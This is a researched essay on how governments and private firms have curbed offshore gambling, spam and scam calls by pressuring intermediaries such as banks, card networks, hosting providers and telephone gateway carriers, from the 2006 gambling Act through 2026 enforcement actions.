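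Foreign banks were largely exempt, though many casinos kept their accounts with them. Rose concluded that the regulators "gave up" and that players who used cheques, wire transfers or foreign cards could keep gambling as before. Lawful gambling firms worried that banks would turn them away. A cautious bank could comply by refusing every gambling customer, and the agencies believed they had no power to make banks serve lawful ones.

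The Federal Reserve and Treasury Department's *Prohibition on Funding of Unlawful Internet Gambling* (2009) postponed banks' original compliance deadline of 1 December 2009 to 1 June 2010, more than three and a half years after the Act became law.

### Listed firms leave, private firms stay

Rose recounts on Gambling and the Law that PartyGaming, without waiting for the bank rules, announced that it would stop taking American players before the first Monday after Congress passed the Act. The other listed gambling companies followed, and he puts the loss in their market value at $8 billion in one day.

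Americans' use of the sites fell at once. *Online Poker Playing Halved in October* (2006), a blog post citing the research firm Nielsen, reported that traffic to the ten largest gambling sites dropped 56% that month. PartyPoker, PartyGaming's poker site, fell from 7.5 million visitors to 2.5 million. These counts cover only the largest sites for one month, so they miss players who moved to smaller ones. The threat of prosecution under the Act, which frightened companies that answered to shareholders, is a better explanation for the fall than the bank rules, which did not yet exist.

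Private companies faced less pressure from investors. PokerStars and Full Tilt Poker kept their American players, and InterGame's *Consolation in consolidation* reported that PokerStars became the largest online poker room after PartyGaming left. Absolute Poker announced that "the U.S. Congress has no control over" its payments. By May 2010 PokerStars had about 40% of the world's online poker players and Full Tilt 20%, while PartyPoker had 6%, according to the University of Hamburg's *Online Poker and the OPD-UHH*. PokerStars complicates Swire's metaphor of elephants and mice, because it was the size of an elephant but could ignore American law for several years, as a mouse could.

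Prosecutors also pursued companies for what they had done before the Act. PartyGaming agreed in 2009 to forfeit $105 million, and one of its founders, Anurag Dikshit, pleaded guilty under the Wire Act and agreed to forfeit $300 million. The payment firm Neteller, which a third of the sites in GAO's survey had advertised, forfeited $136 million under an agreement published by the magazine Card Player. Optimal, a Canadian payment processor listed on NASDAQ, forfeited about $19.2 million, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York in *Canadian Company Optimal Group, Inc. Enters Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2009).

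### The seizures of 15 April 2011

On 15 April 2011, which poker players call Black Friday, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed charges against eleven people connected with PokerStars, Full Tilt and Absolute Poker. They seized five of the companies' web addresses, obtained court orders freezing about 76 bank accounts in 14 countries, and sought at least $3 billion. Their announcement, *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Charges Principals of Three Largest Internet Poker Companies* (2011), accused nine of the defendants of conspiring to commit bank and wire fraud, as well as gambling and money-laundering offences.

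Under the fraud theory, the banks were the victims. Most American banks would not process poker payments, so the companies allegedly disguised them as purchases of goods such as jewellery and golf balls from hundreds of non-existent online shops. In a 2009 document, PokerStars acknowledged using company names that "strongly imply the transaction has nothing to do with PokerStars". The maximum sentence for this conspiracy was 30 years, compared with five under the 2006 Act. The banks' refusal had made the more serious charge possible by giving the companies a reason to lie about the payments.

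The theory also made prosecutors less dependent on whether poker was illegal, because lying to a bank could be fraud either way. The gambling charges required a violation of another law, and the indictment cited only New York law. Shorey and Holtzman (2011), in *The DOJ's Wrath Descends on Internet Poker*, found no binding New York decision on whether poker was a game of chance, and a South Carolina court had ruled that skill mattered more than chance in one common version.

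After banks had found and closed many of the disguised accounts, PokerStars and Full Tilt looked for banks that would knowingly process their payments. Prosecutors alleged that Chad Elie, a payment processor, and an associate invested $10 million in SunFirst, a small Utah bank, for a stake of more than 30%, and that in return its vice-chairman, John Campos, agreed to process poker payments and took a $20,000 bonus. Police arrested Elie and Campos on the day prosecutors announced the charges. Eight other defendants, including the poker companies' founders, were outside the United States.

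American authorities could reach the companies more easily through their .com web addresses, which depended on a registry in the United States. Visitors to the sites found an FBI notice. Within days the Justice Department agreed to return the addresses of PokerStars and Full Tilt so that the companies could refund American players and keep serving customers abroad, under an independent monitor. Garcia (2011) reported in *Prosecutions turn online poker into a shaky bet* that both companies had stopped real-money games in the United States.

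PokerScout, a firm that tracks online poker, counted an average of more than 77,000 people playing for real money worldwide before the seizures and just over 60,000 in the four days after them, a fall of 22%. Traffic fell 24% at PokerStars, 49% at Full Tilt and 45% on the network that included Absolute Poker. Sites that still took Americans, such as Bodog and Carbon Poker, gained players, but PokerScout's owner called the gains meager compared with the number who had stopped playing.

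The Las Vegas Sun (2011) emphasised that players were moving to other sites, reporting that traffic on the smaller Merge Network had risen 77% in three weeks. The rise may have involved few players. If Merge had started with 2,000, it would have gained about 1,500, less than a tenth of the 17,000 who had disappeared from the worldwide count. That count includes players who moved to other sites that PokerScout tracked, so the fall of 17,000 already accounts for some of this movement.

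These figures also cover players worldwide, and PokerStars said the United States provided less than half its business, according to Card Player. Assuming every missing player was American, American play fell by nearly three-quarters if Americans had made up 30% of all players, and by about half if they had made up 45%. Some of the missing players may have been foreigners who lost access when the addresses changed, or Americans whose money was stuck in their old accounts. Four days is also too short to show how many players came back.

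The bank rules seem to have had less effect than the seizures. Hamburg's figures show about 73,600 players worldwide in May 2010, just before the rules took effect, slightly fewer than PokerScout counted the following April. Growth elsewhere could have hidden a fall in the United States, but there was no drop like the one after the seizures. This comparison favours Goldsmith over Johnson and Post. It gives less support to Mann and Belzley's preference for placing duties on payment firms, at least when those duties have as many exemptions as the bank rules did.

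Players who had broken no federal law bore some of the cost. Robert Fellner, a professional in Las Vegas, had about $250,000 on PokerStars when it closed to Americans. PokerStars later settled for $731 million, including money to repay Full Tilt's customers, according to vLex's *DOJ Online Poker Settlement Unleashes Two Top Brands*. By 2021, some states had licensed online gambling and some offshore casinos had turned to cryptocurrency, but Batt reported that year that illegal offshore sites were still thriving.

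### Antigua at the World Trade Organization

Antigua had built its gambling industry to replace falling income from tourism. After Cohen's conviction it complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that the United States had promised to let foreign firms offer gambling services. The American list of commitments under the WTO's agreement on services included "recreational services", and the judges ruled, to the American government's surprise, that this covered online betting.

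The United States replied that its laws protected public morals, which the agreement allows. In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the federal laws were necessary for that purpose. But a separate statute on horse racing appeared to let American companies take remote bets, and the United States lost on this narrow point because it could not show that it treated foreign companies equally. Instead of changing its laws, it announced in May 2007 that it would withdraw its commitment on gambling. Canada, the European Union and Japan accepted better access to other American markets, such as warehousing, as compensation.

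Antigua claimed losses of $3.443 billion a year, which the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) put at more than three times the size of Antigua's economy in its *Statement on Internet Gambling* (2007). USTR had argued for $500,000. According to the American Society of International Law's *The WTO Gambling Dispute*, USTR started with Antigua's $47 million of exports in the relevant category, counted only the 7% that it attributed to horse racing, and reduced the result because Antigua's share of the market had shrunk. Two of the three arbitrators agreed to count only horse racing, and the panel set the figure at $21 million a year.

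The award allowed Antigua to retaliate but did not entitle it to payment. Antigua was so small that ordinary trade sanctions would have hurt its own people more than Americans, so the arbitrators allowed it to suspend protection for American intellectual property, such as films and software. It could do this only up to the annual limit, and probably only within its own market. USTR warned that retaliating would drive away foreign investors. Antigua had a ruling in its favour but little means of enforcing it, much the same difficulty American prosecutors had had with Cohen's partners.

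In 2017 Antigua calculated that the United States owed it about $200 million and had offered about $2 million, according to *US Misrepresentations Called Out By Antigua In Online Gambling Case At WTO* (New, 2017). Antigua News (2023) reported that the United States had still paid nothing.

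## Spam and scam calls since 2003

Spammers, like offshore casinos, often operated abroad and relied on Americans paying by card. American authorities targeted the senders first, and private companies later put most of the pressure on the spammers' suppliers. Researchers measured the effects of both approaches.

### What the CAN-SPAM Act punished

The CAN-SPAM Act, in force since January 2004, is a conduct rule for advertising email. It leaves unsolicited advertising legal but requires accurate sender information, an honest subject line, a postal address and a working way to opt out. To keep spammers from hiding, it also made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to send spam through hacked computers, relay it through other people's servers to deceive recipients, falsify its routing information, register email accounts or web addresses under false details, or falsely claim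 blocks of internet addresses. A company that profits from spam can be liable even if nobody can identify the sender.

Congress asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, to review the CAN-SPAM Act after two years. The FTC's *Effectiveness and Enforcement of the CAN-SPAM Act* (2005) counts 20 cases brought by the agency and more than 30 by the Justice Department, state attorneys general and internet providers. Four criminal prosecutions had each ended in a guilty plea. A former AOL employee who stole the company's customer list and offered it to a spammer was sentenced to 15 months in prison. A man who, without permission, used an internet provider's computers to advertise holiday timeshares was sentenced to 12 months.

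The effect on spam is hard to see. The filtering company MX Logic classed 67% of the email it handled in the first eight months of 2005 as spam, nine percent less than a year earlier, and the FTC took this as a sign of progress. But InformationWeek's *Can-Spam Law 'Big Disappointment'* reported that another filtering company, IronPort, had measured a doubling of spam in the year to October 2006. According to MX Logic, the share of spam that complied with the Act had never exceeded 7%, and it stayed below 1% in 2006. Both companies sold protection against spam, but compliance would still be very low even if their figures were far off.

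The FTC had particular trouble with foreign spammers. It could not make a foreign registrar, a company that issues web addresses, reveal who owned a site. It also could not require the firms it questioned to keep an investigation secret, so suspects could learn of it and move their money abroad. The FTC gave three examples of successful international cases, but the defendants in all three were based in the United States. One defendant sent spam from computers around the world, moved the proceeds to Latvia and gave a Swedish contact address. He agreed to pay $485,000. In a case against sellers in Australia, the FTC needed an Australian agency's help even to serve the court papers.

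Internet providers did a good deal to reduce spam without any new legal duty. Hijacked home computers sent an estimated 60% to 80% of all spam, so some providers blocked the channel these machines used to send email directly and limited how many messages a subscriber could send. One provider told the FTC that spam from hijacked machines on its network had fallen almost to zero. This fits Mann and Belzley's view that market incentives were already pushing such firms to act. However, there were about 10,000 providers worldwide, and spammers could use computers on the networks of those that did nothing.

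### Disconnecting McColo

McColo, a hosting company in California, rented servers to the operators of several botnets, networks of hijacked computers that send spam on command. Complaints to McColo had achieved little. In November 2008 the Washington Post showed its findings about McColo's customers to Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, the two companies that connected McColo to the internet. Both cut off service, and McColo went offline on 11 November. Six major botnets lost contact with their controllers, and according to reports at the time, worldwide spam fell to as little as a third of its previous level.

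Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, checked this against seven weeks of email at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Legitimate email stayed fairly steady, at 1.1 to 1.6 million messages on most weekdays, while spam fell sharply. Spam also varied much less from day to day, which suggests that a few large senders had produced most of it.

The benefit depended on how a provider filtered its email. One of the British provider's filters, which rejected messages to addresses that did not exist, had stopped as many as 900,000 messages on some days but stopped only about 50,000 a day after the disconnection. Blacklists of known spamming computers also caught far less. A provider that relied only on blacklists would therefore have seen a smaller percentage fall in spam than one that scanned the content of messages.

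Spam began to rise again within two weeks of the McColo shutdown. *Spam levels recover* (Martin, 2009) reported that, by Google's measurements, spam took four months to return to its old level. Google's researchers thought spammers were building sturdier botnets and running some below full capacity to avoid attention. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (DiBenedetto, Massey and colleagues, 2009) found that spam had fallen in 87% of the regions that sent it, but that the number of computers identified as sources kept growing.

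If spam fell by two-thirds and then recovered evenly over four months, disconnecting McColo spared recipients about 40 days' worth of spam. That was a good result for one newspaper investigation and two companies' decisions. But McColo's customers still had their businesses and could rent servers elsewhere, so most of the harm returned when they moved. McColo was in California, where American authorities could easily reach it, but this made no lasting difference because its services were easy to replace.

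### The chain behind one email

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for a service that spammers could not replace as easily as hosting. They traced spam for medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software from the inbox to the delivery of the order.

"Click Trajectories" (2011) uses a Viagra advertisement emailed by a botnet in October 2010 to show how many firms a sale involved. The link led to a web address that a Russian registrar had issued nine days earlier. A machine in China directed the buyer's browser to a server in Brazil, which displayed a shop called Pharmacy Express. The payment page came from Turkey. The buyer's bank paid a bank in Azerbaijan, and ten days later a packet of pills arrived from Chennai, India.

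Spammers usually advertised shops they did not own. An affiliate programme supplied the website design, arranged payment and delivery, and paid the spammer a commission of 30% to 50% on each sale. If one spammer was arrested, the programme could still recruit others.

Levchenko and colleagues collected nearly a billion links from spam between August and October 2010 and crawled the web addresses behind 98% of them. They grouped the shops into 45 programmes and tried to make 120 purchases, using a new prepaid Visa card for each so that the records would show which bank received the money. Banks authorised 76 of the payments and 56 went through. All but seven of the paid orders arrived. To limit harm, the researchers bought no prescription medicines and paid no programme more than $277.

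Spammers had many alternatives to even their largest suppliers. One Russian registrar had issued almost 40% of the web addresses, and a Romanian company hosted over 10% of the web servers. But there were about 900 accredited registrars, and web addresses could cost less than a dollar each in bulk. Spammers could also choose from thousands of hosting companies and millions of hijacked computers. Even hosting that promised to ignore complaints could cost as little as $30 a month.

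Banks were much scarcer, and only 13 handled the 76 authorised payments. After weighting the programmes by how much spam advertised them, Levchenko and colleagues found that three banks, in Azerbaijan, St Kitts and Latvia, handled payments for over 95% of the goods. This figure assumes that all of a programme's shops used the same bank, because the researchers had not bought from every web address. Their purchases contradicted that assumption only twice.

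Few banks would knowingly accept merchants who sell through spam. A new merchant account took days or weeks to open, and the researchers could not find a middleman who would provide one in less than five days. They kept placing orders for four months after the main study. Many programmes changed banks in that time, but only one bank was new to the list.

The banks were abroad, in countries where the sales were not clearly illegal. Levchenko and colleagues therefore proposed that American card-issuing banks refuse certain kinds of payment to blacklisted foreign banks, much as they already refused gambling payments. Investigators could update the blacklist with a few test purchases faster than a programme could open a new account. The proposal depended on merchants describing their business accurately to the card networks, and most of them did at that time. The researchers thought this might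 be because Visa imposed large fines for false descriptions.

### Complaints to Visa

In June 2011 Visa classified online pharmacies as high-risk, announced larger fines, and required any bank signing up new high-risk online merchants to have $100 million in equity. Owners of the counterfeited brands then made test purchases, traced the merchant's bank and complained. Krebs on Security (2012) explains that the card networks' contracts forbid merchants to sell goods that are illegal in the buyer's country. The merchant's bank could contest the complaint. Otherwise it had to stop the sales or face escalating fines.

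Like the earlier fines on casinos' banks, this worked as a rule on enabling services, but it came from private contracts, and no judge or police officer had to act.

McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, measured the effect of the complaints. Over two years they attempted 676 orders from 25 pharmacy and 15 software programmes, and 429 succeeded. They also obtained the dates of about 170 complaints against the merchant accounts of more than 25 programmes. In all but a handful of cases, the account went out of use within 30 days.

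Programmes also abandoned accounts that had drawn no complaint, and the researchers used these as a comparison. The table shows what happened when the researchers next ordered from a programme after one of its accounts went out of use.

| Account that went out of use | Next payment at the same bank | Next payment at a new bank | No further successful order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy, no complaint (141) | 35% | 47% | 18% |
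| Pharmacy, complaint (32) | 9% | 78% | 13% |
| Software, no complaint (44) | 41% | 41% | 18% |
| Software, complaint (16) | 13% | 50% | 38% |

Complaints mostly forced pharmacies to change banks, and pharmacies that drew complaints were no more likely than the others to stop selling. Software programmes were about twice as likely to stop. The numbers are small, and some merchants may have refused orders only because they recognised the researchers.

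Other evidence points to a collapse in sales of counterfeit software. In November 2011 one large software company began complaining about every account it could find, including each new one that a programme opened. That month the operators of one programme, OEMPay, told their affiliates that their bank had stopped working and that they were closing the programme while they looked for another bank. Soon afterwards a user of a Russian-language forum wrote that "All OEM affiliate programs have closed" ("OEM" was the trade's name for pirated software). At about the same time a Latvian bank that had served software programmes was affected by a banking crisis, which may explain a little of the disruption.

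The pharmacy trade was larger and more profitable, and the complaints against it were less thorough, but they still cost the programmes money. In a forum post that Krebs on Security translated, one manager wrote that fines of $25,000 for each web address selling brands such as Viagra began in November 2011, and that every sizeable programme had paid hundreds of thousands of dollars. Some banks had stopped serving pharmacies altogether.

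### What a replacement costs

According to McCoy and colleagues, a merchant can replace a suspended web address within minutes for a few dollars, but replacing a bank can take weeks, and the merchant may also forfeit hundreds of thousands of dollars. Banks that serve high-risk merchants commonly keep 10% of their sales for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and card network fines, and a merchant can lose all of that money if someone complains of criminal activity.

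Levchenko and colleagues had already suggested measuring the damage to a business as the cost of the replacement plus the revenue lost while waiting for it. Suppose a pharmacy programme sells $1 million of pills a month and earns $5,000 a day in profit, and its bank holds back 10% of sales for six months. If the programme loses its only web address and takes ten minutes to replace it, it loses about $35 in profit and pays a few dollars for the new one. If it loses its bank account for three weeks, it loses $105,000 in profit and up to $600,000 in held-back money, and its affiliates may leave for a programme that can still pay them. An investigator can identify the bank by making a purchase for a few tens of dollars.

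How hard a provider is to replace is therefore a better test of a chokepoint than its market share. A Russian registrar issued almost 40% of the web addresses, but a spammer who lost its services could switch to another registrar the same day.

How hard it is to replace a supplier also depends on what other suppliers do. A bank account was hard to replace because few banks would accept the merchant, and a persistent complainant could make it harder still. McCoy and colleagues think the software campaign succeeded because it was likely to ruin each new banking relationship quickly, so even banks specialising in risky customers had no reason to accept the merchants. They found that occasional closures raised the programmes' costs but did not usually lead them to shut down.

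### How merchants adapted

The merchants first tried to identify the test buyers. Fourteen pharmacy programmes telephoned customers to confirm their orders, and others asked for a scan of a driving licence or a prescription. Some refused cards from particular banks or stopped taking Visa from American customers. A few served only existing customers, although repeat orders made up only about 30% of sales at one programme. These checks also drove away real buyers. After his programme began demanding photo identification, one affiliate estimated that only about 10% of his orders were going through.

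Merchants also found ways to avoid complaints. Only a brand's owner could complain about counterfeits of its products, so two programmes that sold software kept their banks by dropping the products of the company that was complaining. Pharmacies began to advertise sildenafil citrate instead of Viagra, though many American customers may not have known that they were the same drug.

Other merchants lied about what they sold, as the offshore casinos had done. In 2010 close to 90% of pharmacy payments carried an accurate code for the type of business. After Visa singled out the pharmacy codes for attention, almost half the payments over eight months carried a false code, such as the one for cosmetics or groceries. In the last two months the share was closer to 70%. One programme selling software took payments through the account of a car rental agency in Spain. Such arrangements rarely lasted,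 because a bank could close the account as soon as it learned of the deception, without a complaint from a brand owner.

Some merchants tried other forms of payment, including Western Union, cash on delivery and Bitcoin, without much success. Stefan Savage, who co-wrote both studies, estimated in a reader comment on Krebs on Security that sales fell to about a tenth when a shop lost card payments, because American customers would not use the alternatives. He expected exceptions when buyers were frightened, like ransomware victims, or wanted something badly enough, like some opioid buyers and online gamblers.

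The spam record supports Mann and Belzley's claim that payment firms make better gatekeepers than hosts, at least when ordinary shoppers are paying. The most effective campaign needed no new liability because it relied on existing contracts. Neither study counted honest merchants who lost their accounts or paid more for them, so the cost to lawful businesses is unknown.

### Carriers that bring in foreign calls

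Savage's exception for frightened buyers covers many victims of scam calls. A caller who has convinced a pensioner that the police are about to arrest her can tell her how to pay, so a rule for card networks alone would miss much of this fraud. But a call to a phone number must reach the victim through a phone company in the victim's country, and the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has imposed duties on these companies.

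Scam callers often "spoof" their calls by making a false number appear on the victim's phone. American carriers must therefore use a caller authentication system called STIR/SHAKEN, described in the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026). The carrier that puts a call onto the network attaches a digitally signed record with its own name, the caller's number and a grade of A, B or C for how much it knows about its customer and the customer's right to use that number. The carrier that delivers the call checks the signature and can use the result when deciding whether to block the call or label it suspicious. The system works only on internet-based phone networks. A valid signature does not show that the caller is honest, since a fraudster may have a real right to a number.

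Foreign carriers do not have to follow American rules, so regulating calls from abroad relies heavily on gateway providers, the American companies that receive calls directly from a foreign carrier and pass them to another American carrier. The FCC (2022) called their networks "the key entry point for foreign-originated robocalls". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Imposes Robocall Obligations on Gateway Providers* (2022) describes the duties the FCC imposed on them. Gateway providers had to start signing unsigned calls by 30 June 2023. They must also respond within 24 hours when investigators trace a suspicious call, block illegal traffic, and run what amounts to a know-your-customer check on the carriers that send them calls. The FCC (2023) later required some carriers in the middle of a call's route to sign calls too.

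Carriers must also file their plans for preventing illegal calls in the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database. The legal briefing *FCC Shifts Regulatory Landscape for Gateway Providers; Proposed Rules Signal Further Changes* explains that American carriers must block foreign carriers that are not in it. The database names the firms that carriers may deal with, the reverse of the "hot list" Mann and Belzley proposed. It may also make a gateway harder to replace. Without a shared list, a foreign carrier that one gateway rejects can try another, but a carrier missing from the database should be unable to use any American gateway. It could still try to send its calls through a registered foreign carrier.

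The database works only if gateway providers check it. In April 2026 the FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2026) proposed a $4.5 million penalty for the gateway provider Voxbeam. The FCC alleges that over four days in spring 2025 Voxbeam carried calls with American caller numbers from a foreign carrier that was not in the database. The Record's *FCC proposes $4.5 million fine for voice service provider* identified the carrier as Axfone, a Czech company, and reported that some of the calls impersonated financial companies. PYMNTS's *FCC Alleges Voxbeam Enabled Bank Impersonation Robocalls* reported that the investigation began when a financial institution complained that its customers were getting fraudulent calls that seemed to come from its own fraud-reporting number. The allegations and penalty were not final, and Voxbeam had the right to respond.

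In another 2026 case, the FCC traced calls impersonating local and federal law enforcement agencies to a gateway provider called RGTN, which had carried one of them that April. These two cases show that gateways were still letting in scam calls well after the 2023 deadline, though they don't show how many get through.

The FCC proposed stricter rules in spring 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes to Clarify and Expand Know-Your-Customer Obligations for Voice Providers* (2026) describes a plan to make carriers verify each customer's name, physical address and other details before providing service. Carriers that broke the rules would pay a penalty for each illegal call. In May the FCC proposed more specific checks on the companies that pass calls along and tougher conditions for giving a call a high grade. It acknowledged that its measures "are only as effective as the voice service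 providers that implement them".

Some of the burden would fall on honest customers. Under the proposals, as Telecom Ramblings' *Beyond the Banners* summarises them, carriers would have to keep identity records for up to four years after a customer leaves, and those records could leak. Gateways would also mark calls from abroad as foreign, which might lead people to ignore genuine calls from relatives or businesses overseas. The rules would apply only to calls that use the public telephone network, so scammers could avoid the gateways by using messaging apps.

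## Gambling since 2011: licences, blocking and crypto payments

After 2011, governments increasingly licensed online gambling instead of trying to ban it, and aimed enforcement at operators without a licence. The 2006 Act had exempted bets that a state authorises within its own borders, and Michigan is among the states that now license online casinos and poker rooms. Great Britain requires a licence from any operator that serves people there, wherever the operator is based, according to Greo Evidence Insights' *Global approaches to tackling illegal gambling*. Finland and Hungary, which had tried to reserve some online gambling for a monopoly, were moving to licences by 2024.

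If online gambling is banned, people who want to gamble online can only use offshore sites. Licensed sites give them a legal alternative that pays tax and checks ages. Conduct rules also work better on licensed operators, because the regulator can take away their licences. Regulators mostly can't reach unlicensed operators, so they put pressure on the internet providers, payment firms and advertisers that connect those operators to customers.

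### How much gambling stays with licensed sites

Regulators judge this strategy by channelisation, the share of gambling that takes place with licensed operators. If licensed sites take €2 billion a year from customers and unlicensed sites take €500 million, channelisation is 80%. The first number comes from operators' reports and tax returns. Analysts must estimate the second from evidence such as surveys and bank records, and their estimates often disagree. Greo says many regulators therefore pay more attention to the trend than to the precise figure.

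French law bans online casino games other than poker, and the French regulator estimated the market for unlicensed casino sites at between €748 million and €1.5 billion in 2022. Regulus Partners' *Reducing online gambling black markets* (2024) calculated that this was 27% to 42% of all online gambling in France, so channelisation, the share of gambling that goes to licensed sites, was between 58% and 73%. For Britain, Regulus cited an estimate that £2.7 billion a year, about 2.1% of online stakes, went to unlicensed sites, which implies channelisation of about 98%. It estimated that even the most effective monopolies, such as Norway's, kept only about 40% of their markets.

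Entain, a large licensed gambling company in Britain, published the Regulus report, which argues that taxes, stake limits and checks on whether customers can afford their losses drive gamblers to unlicensed sites. Entain would benefit if ministers agreed. The report's British evidence is that the largest licensed firms lost about nine percentage points of market share in the year to March 2023, after tightening their checks. But according to the report, the revenue went to about 200 smaller firms that also held British licences. The claim that customers would leave the licensed market if every firm applied the checks is therefore an inference.

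Regulus also scored 13 jurisdictions on how tightly they restricted games, prices and choice of operator, and found that the stricter ones had larger unlicensed markets. Many of the market sizes were Regulus's own estimates, so the correlation is only weak supporting evidence.

The measured size of the unlicensed market also depends on the unit used. If licensed sites kept 4p of every pound staked and unlicensed sites kept 8p, an unlicensed share of 2.1% of stakes would be about 4% of what gamblers lose. Counting customers would give another answer, because about 10% of them supply about 85% of revenue, according to Regulus. If one in ten of those heavy gamblers moved offshore, licensed firms would lose 1% of their customers but about 8.5% of their revenue.

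### Blocking websites and payments

An internet provider can block an online casino by refusing to look up its web address for subscribers. The method is cheap, but a determined gambler can switch to another lookup service, and the casino can register a new address.

Norway uses this method alongside restrictions on payments. Greo reports that Norway has blocked 238 sites belonging to 72 companies, and that another 71 sites withdrew from the Norwegian market before the authority acted. Italy had blocked more than 11,400 addresses by September 2025. Britain's Gambling Commission counted 208,088 enforcement actions in the year to that month, most commonly requests that search engines stop listing particular pages.

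These totals measure the regulators' activity and are weak evidence of how gamblers behave. The 72 companies in Norway had more than three sites each, and a casino that opens ten new addresses after a block can add ten entries to the list without gaining a customer.

A better measure is how much people still use the sites. Pierce (2025), the Commission's director of enforcement, reported in *Confronting the threat* that British users' engagement with 160 sites the Commission had targeted was 32% lower after three months. Pierce acknowledged that disruption often moves gambling elsewhere. If half the lost activity went to other unlicensed sites, the net reduction would be 16%. The figure is also a regulator's assessment of its own work, and Pierce gives no comparison with sites the Commission left alone. The drop fits Goldsmith's prediction that imperfect local controls would still reduce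 use, but it can't show how much they did.

To disrupt payments, the Commission makes test purchases at unlicensed sites and passes the bank details to Visa and Mastercard, much as brand owners did with pharmacies advertised through spam. Test purchases are difficult because the buyer must pass identity and payment checks. Regulus considers payment enforcement important but adds that banks must remain willing to serve customers of licensed sites.

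### Malta and Curaçao

A government that licenses casinos to serve foreign players has a reason to protect them. If a German court orders a Maltese-licensed casino to repay a player's losses, and the casino keeps its money in Malta, the player would normally ask a Maltese court to enforce the judgment. Bill 55 lets Maltese courts refuse to enforce foreign judgments against companies that Malta licenses. This goes further than the passive protection Antigua gave Cohen's partners, because EU members such as Malta normally enforce one another's civil judgments.

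Bill 55 protects a casino's assets in Malta but can't stop German internet providers from blocking the casino's website. An article in IMGL Magazine (2024), a gambling-law journal, therefore recommends that legislatures give regulators remedies that don't depend on Maltese courts, such as injunctions to block sites. Germany's regulator had begun blocking sites in 2023, though German courts had not yet approved the practice.

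The article warns that blocking by American states would probably breach the trade rules on which Antigua won its case. It notes that the United States largely ignored that award and suggests that it could do the same to another small haven if no other treaty prevented it. Most countries would find that advice hard to follow.

Curaçao, a Dutch Caribbean island that licensed many offshore casinos, reformed its licences under outside pressure, but its operators could move to other havens. Michigan has sent letters to casinos run from Curaçao, Costa Rica and Anjouan, an island in the Comoros, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *Michigan orders more unlicensed online casinos to cease operations in state*. One company registered in the Comoros ran all four casinos named in the Michigan Gaming Control Board's *MGCB Orders Four Offshore Online Casinos to Cease Operations in Michigan* (2025). Tightening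 one haven's rules may therefore change where a casino is licensed but not whom it serves.

### Paying a casino without a bank

The merchant codes that banks use to refuse casino payments work only for cards. When a gambler pays in cryptocurrency, the bank sees only a purchase from an exchange, a firm that sells digital coins. The gambler sends the coins from the exchange to an address that the casino supplies. The casino needs no merchant account, so the gambler's bank has no code to check and Visa has no merchant's bank to fine. The gambler's bank also cannot reverse the transfer, as it can with a card payment.

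A bank could refuse all payments to exchanges, but that would also block customers buying coins lawfully. The exchange is the remaining intermediary, and states have since required exchanges to check their customers.

Stake, the best-known crypto casino, had gross gaming revenue of $4.7 billion in 2024, according to a Forbes profile cited by Florida's attorney general. Without adjusting for inflation, that is more than the $3.5 billion that analysts' forecasts implied for the global online gambling industry in 2002. As Savage expected, gamblers were among the customers willing to pay in unfamiliar ways.

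Some offshore casinos still accept cards, however. Public Gaming's *Michigan Gaming Control Board continues cease-and-desist campaign* (2025) reported that a group of them offered credit cards and PayPal as well as cryptocurrency. The casinos presumably want customers who would not buy cryptocurrency to bet, so pressure on payment firms can still reduce their business.

Because payment blocks miss customers who pay in crypto, regulators have also turned to the companies that help casinos find customers. The British Commission refers unlicensed sites to Google, Bing and Yahoo for removal from search results, and has approached Meta, TikTok, X and YouTube about advertising. The three search engines have about 97% of the British market, but delisting is a weak control because the sites often reappear.

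### Florida sues the payment firms

In the United States, much of the recent enforcement concerns sweepstakes casinos, which describe themselves as free games. A customer buys "Gold Coins", which have no cash value, and receives a second currency with them, called "Stake Cash" on Stake.us, the American site. Florida alleges that someone who pays $50 for a package gets about 50 units of Stake Cash and, after betting them three times, can exchange what remains for about a dollar each. Players can also take winnings in cryptocurrency or gift cards.

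Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed two lawsuits on 19 August 2026. One is against companies in the Stake group and two individuals, Bijan Tehrani and Ed Craven. The other is against VGW, which runs Chumba Casino, LuckyLand and Global Poker and, according to the complaint, had revenue of more than $5 billion in 2025. According to Legal Sports Report's *Florida AG Sues Stake, VGW Over Illegal Gambling*, both complaints rely on Florida's gambling laws and its consumer protection law, which WPLG's *Florida sues online casinos with ‘dual-currency model’* (2026) identifies as the Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act.

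The suits also name five payment companies, with Worldpay, Trustly and Yodlee in the VGW case and Praxis and Breeze Labs in the Stake case. According to The Paypers' *Florida AG sues payments processors tied to sweepstakes casinos*, Florida argues that the processors knew or should have known that the sites had no licence in the state, because other states had already sent orders to sweepstakes casinos or sued them, and that processors who carried on were "willfully blind". Uthmeier had also warned payment firms directly, in a letter to Visa and a notice telling processors that helping illegal gambling sites might violate the state's racketeering law (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Announces Illegal Gaming Enforcement Operation Results*, 2026).

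This theory depends on the processors' fault, which Mann and Belzley thought irrelevant. Florida has to persuade a court first that the games were illegal gambling, and then that the processors took part in it.

The potential penalties are high compared with a processor's fees. Florida seeks up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and up to $15,000 if the customer was a minor, elderly or disabled. If a processor earned $1.50 on a $50 purchase and a court treated each purchase as a violation, a $10,000 penalty would make the business unprofitable once the chance of punishment exceeded about one in 6,700. In *Payment processors targeted in Florida gambling lawsuit* (American Banker), Lucy (2026) wrote that the case could set a precedent for prediction markets, where people trade on the outcome of events, and for the financial firms that work with them.

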